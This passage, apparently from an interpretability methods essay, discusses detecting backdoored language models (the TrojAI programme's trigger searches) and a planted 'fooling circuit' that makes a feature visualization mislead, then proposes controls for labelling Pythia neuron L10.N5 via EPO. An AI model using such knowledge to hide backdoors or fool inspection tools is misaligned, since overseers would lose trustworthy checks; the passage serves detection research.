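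Searches can also expose tampering without recovering the trigger. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) covers a US research programme in which teams tried to identify models with backdoors. In a 2024 round on language models, two teams that searched for triggers achieved an AUC of 1.00, meaning their scores perfectly separated the tampered models from the clean ones. According to the report, these methods assume a small, consistent trigger and can work poorly when several triggers lead to one output or when a trigger resembles ordinary data. Both conditions are normal for a feature learned from natural text.

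Researchers can use planted answers to test the controls as well as the searches. In the network that Geirhos and colleagues fitted with a fooling circuit, the "feather" output responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a donut. Repeating the optimization from many independent starts would not reveal the problem, because every run would lead to a donut. Pruning would not reveal it either, because removing parts of the donut would lower the activation. Comparing which other units are active should reveal it, because the optimized image activates the network's donut unit and photographs of feathers do not. Researchers could build a similar circuit into a language model and discard any control that fails to detect it.

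### The controls applied to L10.N5

Thompson and colleagues ran the independent-starts control thoroughly on the "example" neuron. In sixty runs, they found a variety of example phrases that a few exploitable tokens would not have produced.

The EPO runs on random directions are an uneven comparison for L10.N5. Those directions were in the activations passed between layers, whereas L10.N5 is a neuron, and each direction probably had far fewer runs. A matched control would run EPO sixty times on each of several layer 10 neurons with random input weights. At 200 seconds per run, each neuron would take about three hours and twenty minutes. The result would show whether EPO's advantage over the corpus at normal fluency comes from L10.N5 itself or from making sixty attempts.

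The published work does not appear to include the remaining controls for L10.N5. Thompson and colleagues showed the effects of replacing tokens only for other neurons. A researcher could start with the text that begins "Longlowball in percent apart used number" and ends in "so for example". One edit would keep the opening words but replace the ending with one unrelated to examples, and another would put an ordinary sentence before "so for example". If the odd words raise the activation with any ending, part of the neuron's response has nothing to do with examples. If they raise it only when an example phrase follows, they may be strengthening the signal that the label describes.

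Running EPO on neurons in a random network that keeps Pythia's embeddings would show whether Pythia's neuron groups "example", "eg" and "ejemplo" only because their embeddings are similar. If random neurons often grouped such words too, the grouping would be weak evidence that Pythia's neuron had learned anything. Comparing the earlier neurons active on "example f.ie." with those active on ordinary example phrases would test whether the stacked form combines two familiar signals.

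Setting L10.N5 to zero on optimized phrases and on real sentences containing "for example" would show whether later layers respond to both in the same way. A model trained on a different corpus would be a better test of transfer than the other Pythia models, which were trained on the same data, and would better show whether the odd opening words depend on Pythia's own overlaps.

A label based only on the optimized text would probably predict the neuron's strongest activations on unseen passages, since the top dataset examples already agree with it. It is unclear how well the label would predict activations between 0 and 5, where many unrelated prompts also activate the neuron. Accuracy near chance in that range would mean that "example" describes only the upper range, while good accuracy would mean that the unrelated prompts EPO found there are rare in natural text.

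Researchers could make a planted comparison here too, by training a linear probe on Pythia-12B to detect phrases that introduce examples and then running EPO on the probe's direction. They would know the right label in advance. If the texts that activated the probe most strongly also began with strings like "Longlowball in percent", such openings would be a by-product of the search, and researchers could disregard them when labelling L10.N5.
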